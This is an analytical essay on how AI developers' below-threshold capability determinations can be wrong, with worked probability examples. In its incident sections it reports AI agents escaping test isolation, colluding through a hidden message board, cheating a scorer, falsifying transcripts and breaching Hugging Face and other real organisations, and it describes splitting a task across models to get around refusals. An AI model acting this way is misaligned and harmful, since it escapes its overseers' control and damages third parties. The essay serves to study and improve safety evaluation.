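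Anthropic had changed the threshold two weeks before it published this assessment. The table compares the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). The changelog dates the revision to version 3.3 (26 May) and lists no later change to this threshold.

| | February wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
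| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers to obtain and use a weapon | Substitutes for scarce human expertise, so that a team can complete the whole process |
| Example of an attacker | A moderately resourced team with expert backing | A programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| Whom the team would otherwise need | Nobody specified | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds |
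| Point of comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The revision made the test of help harder to meet and the test of harm easier. Anthropic's statement about well-resourced attackers closely resembles the February test of help. It's still unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the February threshold, because Anthropic didn't say whether the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The published evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that, under the new wording, a finding of significant help to expert teams was no longer enough to meet the test of help.

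Anthropic described the change on its policy page as a revision "to better track the threat model of concern". In a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces, it called the change a clarification and argued that its reasons for clearing earlier models under the old wording would also hold under the new one. Even if that is right, a model cleared under the new wording would not necessarily be cleared under the old one, because a model that falls short of replacing a specialist may still give a team significant help.

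The new wording is defensible because almost any good research assistant might "significantly help" a team of experts, so a threshold based on help alone could fail to distinguish dangerous models from merely useful ones. Replacement is also easier to test. In the crop-protection exercise for Mythos 5, three teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic regarded this as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might have CB-2 capabilities.

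But assessors can learn less from this design about how much the model helps specialists, because all six teams had access to it. Graders estimated that without AI, the teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce what they produced in 16 hours. This suggests that the model saved the specialists a great deal of time too, but no specialists worked without AI for comparison.

The wording had little effect on the protections for ordinary users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the same model for general use, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, which is close to what it plans under its policy for a model that crosses CB-2. The wording could have mattered more for protection against the theft of model weights. For models over the threshold, the policy recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe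 with stolen weights. Anthropic kept its existing security controls for Mythos 5, and acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological capabilities without safeguards. But crossing the threshold wouldn't have forced the company to do more, because the recommendation is addressed to the whole industry and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

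A pre-mortem could miss this danger if its harm premise says that the group had no world-leading specialist, as the definition of CB-2 requires. Participants then can't suggest a state programme that had several such specialists and used Mythos 5 to finish years sooner. To cover such cases, the developer can hold a second session whose harm premise is that the group had its own experts and would have failed without the model's help.

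### The wrong route

Assessors who rely on a low score on a proxy task assume that nobody could cause the harm without the skill it tests, which is what Barnett and Thiergart require for the task to be valid.

Failure at a proxy task shows that a model can't give the dangerous help if every model that can give that help can also do the task. If instead every model that can do the task can give the help, success is alarming but failure proves nothing. Evaluators usually end up with this second, less useful kind of proxy when they choose an especially impressive task because they reason that any model able to do it would surely be dangerous.

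The assumption is safest when the proxy task is a component of the dangerous one. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. The assumption is weaker when the proxy covers only one of several ways to do the dangerous task.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 two computational biology tasks that it describes as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. In one, the model had to predict and design RNA sequences. In the other, it had to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Anthropic claims that these tasks are necessary for designing new sequences or predicting the properties of new shells. A determination about weapons also depends on the assumption that every serious route to a new weapon requires that kind of design. In any case, the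 verdict on Mythos 5 couldn't have rested on failure at these tasks, because the model did well on both. On the RNA prediction task, it scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of human participants.

The verdict rested on the two weaknesses that Anthropic considered most disqualifying: poor strategic judgment and a lack of original ideas. A challenger can ask whether a team could get around each of these supposed bottlenecks. One failure story might be that the team took its idea from published research and needed the model only to carry it out. This story contradicts the premise that the model's remaining weaknesses would stop the team.

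The developer could test this failure story safely by giving some generalists a promising idea for a harmless research project and asking others to find their own, with both groups using the model. If the generalists who received an idea performed like specialists and the others didn't, a lack of ideas would be a weak barrier, because attackers can get ideas elsewhere. If both groups got stuck on the practical work, the story would be much less plausible.

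Poor strategic judgment is harder to work around, because a team without an expert can check a sum but can't easily tell whether a whole programme is heading for failure. Anthropic found that the model carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

People can also get past an obstacle that stops a model. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network of the "Cooling Tower" simulation, but an attacker with an accomplice inside the company might not need help with that stage. A test that runs from start to finish fairly measures a model working alone, but it may not show what the model would contribute to a team that has already solved the early stages. To test for that, evaluators can also start the model at later points.

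The definition of CB-2 also includes an assumption about the route, that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to developing new weapons. If the main barrier for some groups is instead the amount of competent routine work required, a model could remove that barrier without replacing any world-leading specialist.

Experts can often disprove a claim of necessity with a single counterexample. A developer could give the proxy task to people who have succeeded at a similar but harmless project. If several of them fail it, the skill isn't necessary. The developer could also ask specialists who haven't seen the threat model to list how they would approach the project, then count the approaches that don't use the proxy skill. If every successful person passes the proxy task and every listed approach needs the skill, the assessors have a good answer to the challenger.

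### Several models used together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what happens when an attacker divides a task between two models. They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complied. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless part to the capable model and the easy but malicious part to the weaker one, and so doesn't have to trick the capable model into breaking its rules.

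One of their experiments concerned programs with deliberately planted security flaws. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. The capable model wrote a sound program without being told about the flaw, and the weak model then edited it to include the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and contained the flaw. For comparison, each model also tried the task alone, in a single step or in the same two steps.

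| Weak model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | Combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone, almost always because it refused. Dividing the task into two steps wasn't enough by itself, since Llama 2 70B scored only 3.3% when it did both. But the jump to 42.7% was the largest in the experiment and not typical. Mistral 7B roughly doubled its score, and Mixtral's gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

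The experiment's measurements are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced all the models it tested. It also used artificial problems, and an AI judged the answers because having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. The problems divided neatly into an innocent part and a malicious part, which a longer project may not do.

The result matters most for capability determinations about the weaker model. An assessor who tested Llama 2 70B alone would have correctly reported that it almost never succeeded, but would have missed what it could do when someone else's model did the hard part of the task. A determination about the stronger model is less exposed to this problem if the evaluators tested a helpful-only version, which lacks the refusals that the weak model was used to get around.

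An attacker could still combine two capable models that have different weaknesses. Suppose model A completes the first stage of a project 90% of the time and the second stage 5% of the time, and model B does the reverse. Either model alone completes the whole project 4.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.05). An attacker who uses each model for the stage it does well succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Each developer could test its own model perfectly and report a success rate below 5%.

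Developers are badly placed to notice this, because each usually has an unrestricted version only of its own models, and its policy concerns what those models can do. The CB-2 definition describes what a team could achieve "using the model" but leaves open whether the team may also use other current models. The comparison with a world of 2023 AI does at least make it harder for a developer to dismiss its model's contribution by arguing that a competitor's newer model already offers the same help.

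A challenger with a story about combined models should look at where each model fails. Combining them could help a great deal if they fail at different stages, but if they all fail at the same stage it probably won't, and the story is weak. The direct test is to repeat the proxy task and let the evaluators use any other model an attacker could get, including models with downloadable weights. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep doing this as long as a model is in use, because any new release by another company could create a new combination.

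### Conditions that changed after the determination

A determination describes a model in the circumstances of its tests, and those circumstances can change while the model stays the same.

New tools can change how well a model performs, as Anthropic's test with the gene-therapy virus shows. Models made predictions under five conditions that differed in the software and training data available. Three earlier Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8) did worse with public data on a related virus than with reasoning alone, because the data could mislead them. Mythos 5's performance stayed steady. Anthropic had taken the earlier models' results as a sign that they were capable with the right tools but chose their tools badly. A user could overcome that weakness by choosing the tools for them, or by using a published package with good choices built in.

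Longer use might matter even more. The ordinary version of the RNA task gave models two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while another version gave them 24 hours, two million tokens and eight scored reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5 did better on almost every measure in the longer version, and Anthropic concluded that it becomes more capable when it can learn from the results of earlier attempts. But the time, tokens and reports all changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. An attacker could use a model for months and give it results from real weapons experiments, which evaluators can't run.

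This failure story depends on months of use revealing more ability than weakness in the model, but the opposite is also possible. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive results from short-term use because AI usually does worse in real work than on neat, measurable tasks, and reviewers noticed that Mythos 5 lost track of constraints over long sessions. A developer could test this by having generalists work with the model on a harmless laboratory project for several months and comparing their progress with that of a group without it. The story gains support if the gap between the groups keeps widening and loses it if the gap closes after the first weeks.

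Falling prices let attackers make more attempts. If the price of an attempt falls to a quarter of what it was, an attacker who could afford 10 attempts can make 40. At a success rate of 2% per independent attempt, that raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 55%. Lower prices also let poorer groups take part, so an attacker profile that specifies a budget becomes out of date even if nobody's budget changes.

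Someone who steals the weights can remove refusals, train the model further and run it unmonitored. A correct below-threshold determination should still hold without refusals, since it concerns the model without safeguards. But a group able to steal a frontier model's weights is probably a state, and a state can recruit specialists, so the finding that the model can't replace a specialist offers little reassurance. A state would also be among the well-resourced attackers that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help, though Anthropic did not believe that such states were prioritizing theft of the model.

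Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long a determination about a closed model remains useful. Let *L* be the number of months by which open-weight models lag behind the assessed model in the relevant skill. Let *m* be the number of months of further progress that would take a model over the threshold. If open-weight models advance at the same pace, then:

- after *L* months, anyone can download a model as capable as the one the developer assessed, and train it further;
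- after *L* + *m* months, anyone can download a model that crosses the threshold.

If the lag were six months and the margin four (figures chosen only for illustration), the determination would for about six months be a good guide to what attackers can get. After ten months it would be no guide, though it would still be true of the original model. The developer's plan to watch for new kinds of attack and respond would also no longer protect anyone, because attackers could do the same work on their own computers.

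Anthropic considered Mythos 5 to be "near the border" of CB-2, which suggests a small *m*, so nearly all of the remaining time would come from the lag. That lag has to be measured for the skill in question. For example, OpenAI filtered some biological data out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so a lag measured on general benchmarks could be shorter than the lag in biology.

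The margin is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's first policy required a fixed safety buffer, equivalent to a sixfold increase in the computation behind a model. In October 2024 it dropped that requirement because it thought the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated model improvements to six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. Six months was a compromise between frequency and thoroughness rather than a measurement of how quickly a determination goes out of date.

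A story about changed conditions has its own test, which the developer can run if it has kept the old model and test software. Evaluators repeat the original test exactly, then run it again with today's tools, prices and time limits. If the first run reproduces the old score and the second produces a higher one, conditions have changed. But if evaluators can also get the higher score using only methods that existed at the time of the original test, the original assessors did not elicit enough from the model.

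### The objection that every threat model is incomplete

An assessor could reply to all of these stories that no threat model can include every attacker, route and future tool. A challenger can therefore always call the threat model incomplete, whether the AI model is harmless or dangerous.

The objection matters in practice because Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators should be able to halt the development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions behind their evaluations very probably hold. If the mere possibility of an overlooked route were enough to reject the assumption that the threat model is complete, no developer could meet that standard.

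The objection is valid against vague stories. "Someone used the model in a way we hadn't thought of" could be true of any model, and no result would count against it. The story about the group that took its idea from published research is different, because it contradicts one numbered premise and an experiment with harmless projects could show it to be wrong. A useful failure story has both of these features, so an assessor can answer it with evidence and doesn't have to prove that nothing else is missing.

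A developer can also roughly estimate how many serious routes to harm its threat model is missing, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Two groups of experts list the routes without consulting each other. If one group lists 12, the other lists 10 and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together the groups have found 14, so about one is missing. If only 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 and the groups have found 18, so about 12 are missing.

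The method assumes that the groups think independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Experts with the same training tend to list the same routes and overlook the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. A small overlap between the groups' lists is therefore good evidence that the threat model has gaps, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that it is complete.

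## What recorded incidents say about the failure stories

Most of the failure stories so far are invented. Real incidents provide a check on them, because investigators have established at least some of the causes. For each incident, four questions connect those causes to a capability determination:

1. What determination was in force?
2. Was the harm as severe as the threshold describes?
3. Which premise, if any, was false?
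4. Could a pre-mortem have named that premise beforehand?

Hindsight can distort answers to the last question, since almost any cause looks obvious after an investigation. A fair answer uses only what the assessors or their colleagues knew before the harm.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest case of misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says it is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

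The campaign can't be counted as a below-threshold determination that failed, because Anthropic's report doesn't identify the Claude model or cite any capability determination that the campaign contradicted. Anthropic's public position by then wasn't especially reassuring either. When it announced the campaign in November, it said it had "recently argued" that models had become genuinely useful for cyber operations, based on evaluations in which their abilities doubled in six months. It's unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic made that argument before the attack.

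The severity is also unclear. Anthropic reports that the group reached valuable targets but does not estimate the losses, and stolen intelligence is hard to price. Anthropic's account does not show harm on the scale that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case called severe, such as losses above $1 billion.

The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work doesn't measure uplift either. With people doing only the other 10 to 20%, the same staff could in theory run five to ten times as many operations, but only if all of Claude's work was useful. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the group had to check its claims. A well-resourced group might also have managed the same intrusions without Claude, more slowly or against fewer targets. Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out such attacks may be true, but this campaign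 is weak evidence for it because the group was professional and well funded.

The campaign does support the story in which assessors tested the wrong route. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary security tools that anyone can obtain, and did little advanced development of its own. If assessors had cleared a model because it couldn't find new kinds of software flaw, they would have tested a skill that this group barely needed.

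The case also bears on the premise that a model's weaknesses would stop a capable team. Claude's false claims made the group's work harder, but some of the intrusions still succeeded. Hackers can check a model's claims much faster than a team developing a biological weapon could, so the case is much weaker evidence about CB-2.

Challengers running a pre-mortem in early September 2025 could plausibly have described this kind of attack. Anthropic had already reported a case that summer in which someone used Claude for intrusions while directing it closely. The challengers only had to imagine a better-resourced group directing Claude less. They probably wouldn't have predicted the timing or scale, since Anthropic itself expected these abilities to grow but was struck by how fast they did.

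Developers have continued to find misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Countering misuse of AI*, which the malware database Malpedia indexes under 37 group labels like GTG-1002. That number suggests that misuse has become a routine problem, but it doesn't measure how much harm the groups did, and we can't tell from it whether any would have failed without the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

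In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which use tools to work on a task by themselves, and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack.

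This was a failure to control models during a test, not misuse by an outside attacker. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident still matters for capability determinations because it showed what the models could do and which assumptions about the test were false.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from controlling one part of a server system to having administrator-level access in several systems in under 13 hours. The breach was serious, but its reported consequences were far less severe than mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

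OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 during the incident, on 9 July, a day after agents reached the public internet and two days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber risk but not "Critical", and reported that in testing the model was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". In its August report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

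These statements can both be true. An internal research model drove most of the attack. It was similar in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration and never intended to release it. The July system card doesn't cover it. Sol played a smaller part. One Sol agent reproduced an exploit and ran code on a production server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to get broader access. Other Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. OpenAI rated its August release of Sol as High. The attack therefore doesn't prove that the published determination was wrong, but it gives challengers good reason to ask how well the tests represented real targets.

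It also shows that a determination about released models can leave out a model that is already dangerous inside the company. A pre-mortem on Sol alone could have missed the model that did most of the damage.

METR also found that by collaborating, the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Evaluations that give each agent a separate task and count its successes won't measure what hundreds of agents can do together. This resembles the earlier failure story about combining models from different developers, except that most of the benefit here could come from many copies of the same model.

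The benchmark scores would have revealed little of this ability. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had the correct answer through cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI's scorer didn't check whether agents had used the intended solution, so an assessor couldn't tell from the results which answers came from cheating, or that agents were breaking into a real company.

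Agents given more reasoning effort were also more likely to join the unauthorised discussion. OpenAI had set some effort levels far above those in its products, which is good practice for elicitation. But it had also switched off many safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which made it very important to keep the agents contained.

### What OpenAI's staff knew beforehand

OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble before the attack.

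| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling a security incident in July still did not understand the significance of the messages |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
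| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

When OpenAI previewed Sol in June, it acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. The July system card reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user intended, though such behaviour remained rare.

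A pre-mortem on 7 July could therefore have identified the failure of isolation, but only if people who had seen the alerts took part and wrote down their concerns before hearing from colleagues who considered the problem solved. A group of senior managers might have missed it, because the leaders responsible for the response didn't know what the agents' messages meant.

The table makes the attack look easier to foresee than it was. Investigators selected these events because they knew what happened next, and the reports don't show how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed the signs and failed to act on them. That is a fair account of what happened, but it doesn't establish that a reasonable reviewer would have predicted an attack on another company.

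If the harm premise had been that an outside attacker misused Sol, participants would have had no reason to discuss OpenAI's own tests. To include this kind of failure, a developer needs a separate session with a premise such as "Our models caused serious harm while we were testing them."

Participants almost certainly wouldn't have guessed why the agents chose Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI gave more weight to their search for solutions, though it also described their interest in the scorer. The agents had misunderstood the scorer, which didn't perform the check they were trying to defeat. A failure story could have got all of this wrong and still been useful if it had led OpenAI to test whether the agents could escape.

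The difference between the two accounts also shows that a documented cause can remain unsettled. Three people carried out METR's investigation over six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, though they said the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates and questions and could redact non-public information. METR also found small falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use.

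### Three breaches during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

These weren't misuse by an outside attacker either. Evaluators had told the models to break into fictional targets in a simulation, and the models then reached real ones:

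- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. It continued even after recognising that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

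None of this comes close to catastrophic harm. Anthropic's disclosure cites no capability determination, and the models exploited no complex vulnerabilities, so the breaches don't show that any of the three models was above a threshold.

The false premise concerned the test conditions. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments, the models had internet access when both organisations thought they didn't. The mistake went unnoticed for about three months, from the earliest incidents in April until Anthropic found them in late July.

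A model with unexpected internet access might find help and score too high, or spend its time on irrelevant real systems and score too low. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model turned to a real company after having trouble reaching its simulated target. Anthropic didn't report that the misconfiguration changed any capability conclusion, but assessors would have to check for such an effect before relying on these kinds of runs.

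The breaches also show why tests against well-defended targets can understate the risk. The internal model scanned about 9,000 targets before it compromised one. A model that can break into only one in several thousand organisations would fail almost any test with a single fixed target. It may be of little use to an attacker who wants a particular company's secrets, but a criminal who will accept any victim needs only one success. If a threshold covers such criminals, evaluators should test the model on many targets with realistic differences in security.

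A pre-mortem could easily have named the open internet connection. Engineers know that environments meant to be isolated sometimes aren't, and someone could have checked the connection without knowing what Claude would do. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the breaches. Participants might still have overlooked the connection if they worked only from the usual premises of an inability argument. The numbered premises should therefore also include that the test conditions were what the assessors thought they were.

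### Imagined and documented causes

The documented causes are more ordinary than many imagined ones. A misunderstanding between two companies left a connection open, and warnings inside OpenAI didn't lead the right people to stop a test. Experts asked to explain a catastrophe may overlook such causes because they seem too minor to explain the harm. A facilitator can counter this by asking which routine check, if skipped, would have made the evidence misleading.

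Three cases from two developers can't show which failure stories are most common. Some of these failures would rarely lead to a public incident. If assessors misread a small human trial, for example, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the developer released the trial data or an attack led to a full investigation. The lack of a recorded example is therefore a poor reason to discard a failure story that challengers can test.

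Incidents in one field can still suggest questions for another. The *RiskLens* study by Tang and colleagues approaches this by comparing conditions, since two products can share a technology but differ in their users or safeguards, while an incident in an unrelated field can reveal a relevant mechanism. For example, the false assumption about internet access could also affect a biology test if evaluators wrongly believed the model couldn't consult the scientific literature.

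### Why the lack of a catastrophic case is weak evidence

None of these incidents is a public case in which harm of threshold severity followed a below-threshold determination, but this provides little evidence that developers' determinations are correct.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each wrong determination creates a 5% chance of severe harm in a year, that investigators trace half of such harms to the model, and that 60% of those findings become public. Each wrong determination would then have a 1.5% chance of leading to a public case that year (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6). If ten independent determinations were all wrong, the chance of no public case that year would be 86% (0.985¹⁰). Even if investigators traced every harm and every finding became public, the chance would be 60% (0.95¹⁰), because severe harm is rare.

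Even in the Hugging Face case, identifying who was responsible took luck and cooperation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, and the two companies then matched the stolen credentials. OpenAI had records of what its agents did, but investigators might have no such records after an attack by outsiders running a model on their own computers.

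Victims may not know that anything happened. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its disclosure hadn't noticed the breaches. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity, so a group that worked more slowly might have escaped attention. Anthropic could see only what GTG-1002 did with Claude, not what it may have done with other companies' models.

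Disclosure also depends on the developers. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI published an incident of its own, and might otherwise have found the breaches much later. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. However, harsh findings could discourage companies from inviting independent investigators back. METR acknowledged that this concern influenced some of its judgments while drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, though it stood by its conclusions.

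Public databases can't fully fill these gaps. The collection behind *RiskLens* grew by about 19 incidents a month from May 2023 to October 2024 and by about 84 a month from then until June 2026. Some of that increase may reflect better reporting or collection, and a count of all kinds of AI incidents is weak evidence about catastrophic misuse. A short entry can also obscure an incident's cause. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which includes an AI-generated summary, classes the breaches as a malfunction of Anthropic's models caused by misconfigured test environments. Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. A researcher searching only for operational errors might miss them.

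In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) warn that AI incidents can go unreported or unnoticed, and that past patterns don't predict new threats. They recommend also studying "downward counterfactuals", worse outcomes that a real incident could plausibly have had. A facilitator could apply this to an incident at Hugging Face, in which agents modified a private code repository and proposed a change to its main code that never reached a release. Participants would assume that the change had reached users and caused severe harm. The scenario wouldn't show how often such harm happens, but it would start from abilities that models have already shown, so participants would have to imagine less.

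## How to test the stories and revise the probability of error

A pre-mortem can produce dozens of failure stories, several of them convincing. Before changing its determination, a developer needs to know how much these stories raise the probability of error. It can't work that out from the number of stories or from how persuasive the best one is.

### Why a convincing story is weak evidence

Challengers who must assume that a determination was wrong will usually find a convincing story about how the error happened, even if the determination was sound. Evidence supports a conclusion only if it is more likely to turn up when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that pre-mortems produce a convincing story for 95% of wrong determinations and 80% of sound ones. A developer who put the probability of error at 4.1% should then raise it only to 4.8% after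 hearing such a story (the odds rise from 0.043 to 0.043 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 0.051).

People tend to move further than that because explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely, which is known as the explanation effect. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave people case histories of clinical patients and asked them to explain an event in a patient's later life. Those who had explained an event judged it more likely, even when they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. In a 1991 review of this kind of research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler argued that people who treat a hypothesis as true for the sake of a task start to interpret evidence and look for more as if the hypothesis were true.

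A pre-mortem sets this kind of task. The explanation effect may therefore account for part of the fall in confidence that experimenters have measured after pre-mortems, and that part would happen even if every story were false.

The wording of a question can also inflate estimates. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries. For 280 questions, Friedman asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely the opposite was. The two averages should add up to 100%, but they came to 110% overall and exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions. The officials didn't have to explain anything, so this bias is different from the explanation effect. It would still affect challengers who are only asked "How likely is it that weak elicitation misled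 us?"

A developer can check for this by asking half of its estimators how likely a story is to be true and the other half how likely it is to be false. Before giving a number, estimators who took part in the session could also explain in writing why the determination was right.

### What a story can change

A story should raise the probability of error if it gives good reason to think the original test would have missed a dangerous model. Such a story should lower the test's estimated sensitivity, which is the probability of a positive result when the model is above the threshold.

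In an invented example, assessors think before testing that there is a 30% chance the model is above the threshold. The test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and never gives a false positive, and the result is negative. A challenger then argues that weak elicitation reduced the sensitivity to 0.5.

It helps to imagine 1,000 models in the same position, of which 300 are above the threshold and 700 are below it.

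| | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold that test negative | 30 | 150 |
| Models below the threshold that test negative | 700 | 700 |
| All negative results | 730 | 850 |
| Probability that a model with a negative result is above the threshold | 4.1% | 17.6% |

The same calculation as a formula, with *p* for the prior probability and *s* for the sensitivity, is:

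P(above | negative) = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The test result is the same in both columns, but the probability of error is more than four times as high in the second. If the story is right, the test misses five times as many dangerous models.

The 17.6% applies only if the story is true. If the assessors think there is a 25% chance that it is, they should use an average sensitivity of 0.8 (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9), which gives a probability of error of 7.9%. They can then try to find out which sensitivity is correct.

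That is difficult, because no developer has a collection of models known to be above the threshold to try the test on. A rough substitute is to choose 20 harmless tasks that the model can do with the best settings anyone has found, then run them again with the original test software. If the model still succeeds at 18, the story about weak elicitation is probably wrong. If it succeeds at only 10, a sensitivity of 0.5 is plausible. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for that sensitivity runs from about 0.27 to 0.73, and the probability of error falls from about 24% to 10% across that range. Even this range may be too optimistic, because an attacker might find better settings than the evaluators did.

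A story in which the test used the wrong kind of attacker can also lower the estimate of the test's sensitivity, since a trial with novices may miss the help that a model gives to trained teams. A story in which conditions changed after the test doesn't lower that estimate, but it is a reason to run a new test.

### What a follow-up test adds

Suppose the developer accepts that the original test's sensitivity was 0.5 and runs a second test with better elicitation. The second test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning 5% of models below the threshold test positive. For now, assume that it also detects 80% of the dangerous models that the original test missed.

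| Models that passed the original test | Follow-up negative | Follow-up positive |
|---|---|---|
| 150 above the threshold | 30 | 120 |
| 700 below the threshold | 665 | 35 |
| Probability that the model is above the threshold | 4.3% (30 of 695) | 77% (120 of 155) |

A negative result returns the probability of error almost to what it was before the developer heard the story. A positive result means the determination was probably wrong, though 23% of positive results would be false alarms. If the false-positive rate were 1% instead of 5%, a positive result would raise the probability of error to 94%. The developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate beforehand, by running the test on models that everyone agrees are harmless. Otherwise, assessors who dislike a positive result could dismiss it as a false alarm, and nobody could show how unlikely that is.

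Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a doubt should only restore the original confidence or increase it. In this example, the answer depends on what the developer learned. If a check shows that the original test had a sensitivity of 0.9, the probability of error goes back to 4.1%, because the developer has only confirmed what it already believed. If the follow-up test is then negative too, the probability falls to 0.9% (6 of 671), because the developer has new evidence about the model.

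### When both tests share a flaw

A sensitivity of 0.8 normally describes how a test performs on all models above the threshold. The models that the original test missed may be harder than average to detect, especially if both tests use the same software, tasks or evaluators. The table shows how the result depends on the share of these missed models that the follow-up detects.

| Share of missed models that the follow-up detects | Probability of error if negative | Probability of error if positive |
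|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.3% | 77% |
| 60% | 8.3% | 72% |
| 30% | 13.6% | 56% |
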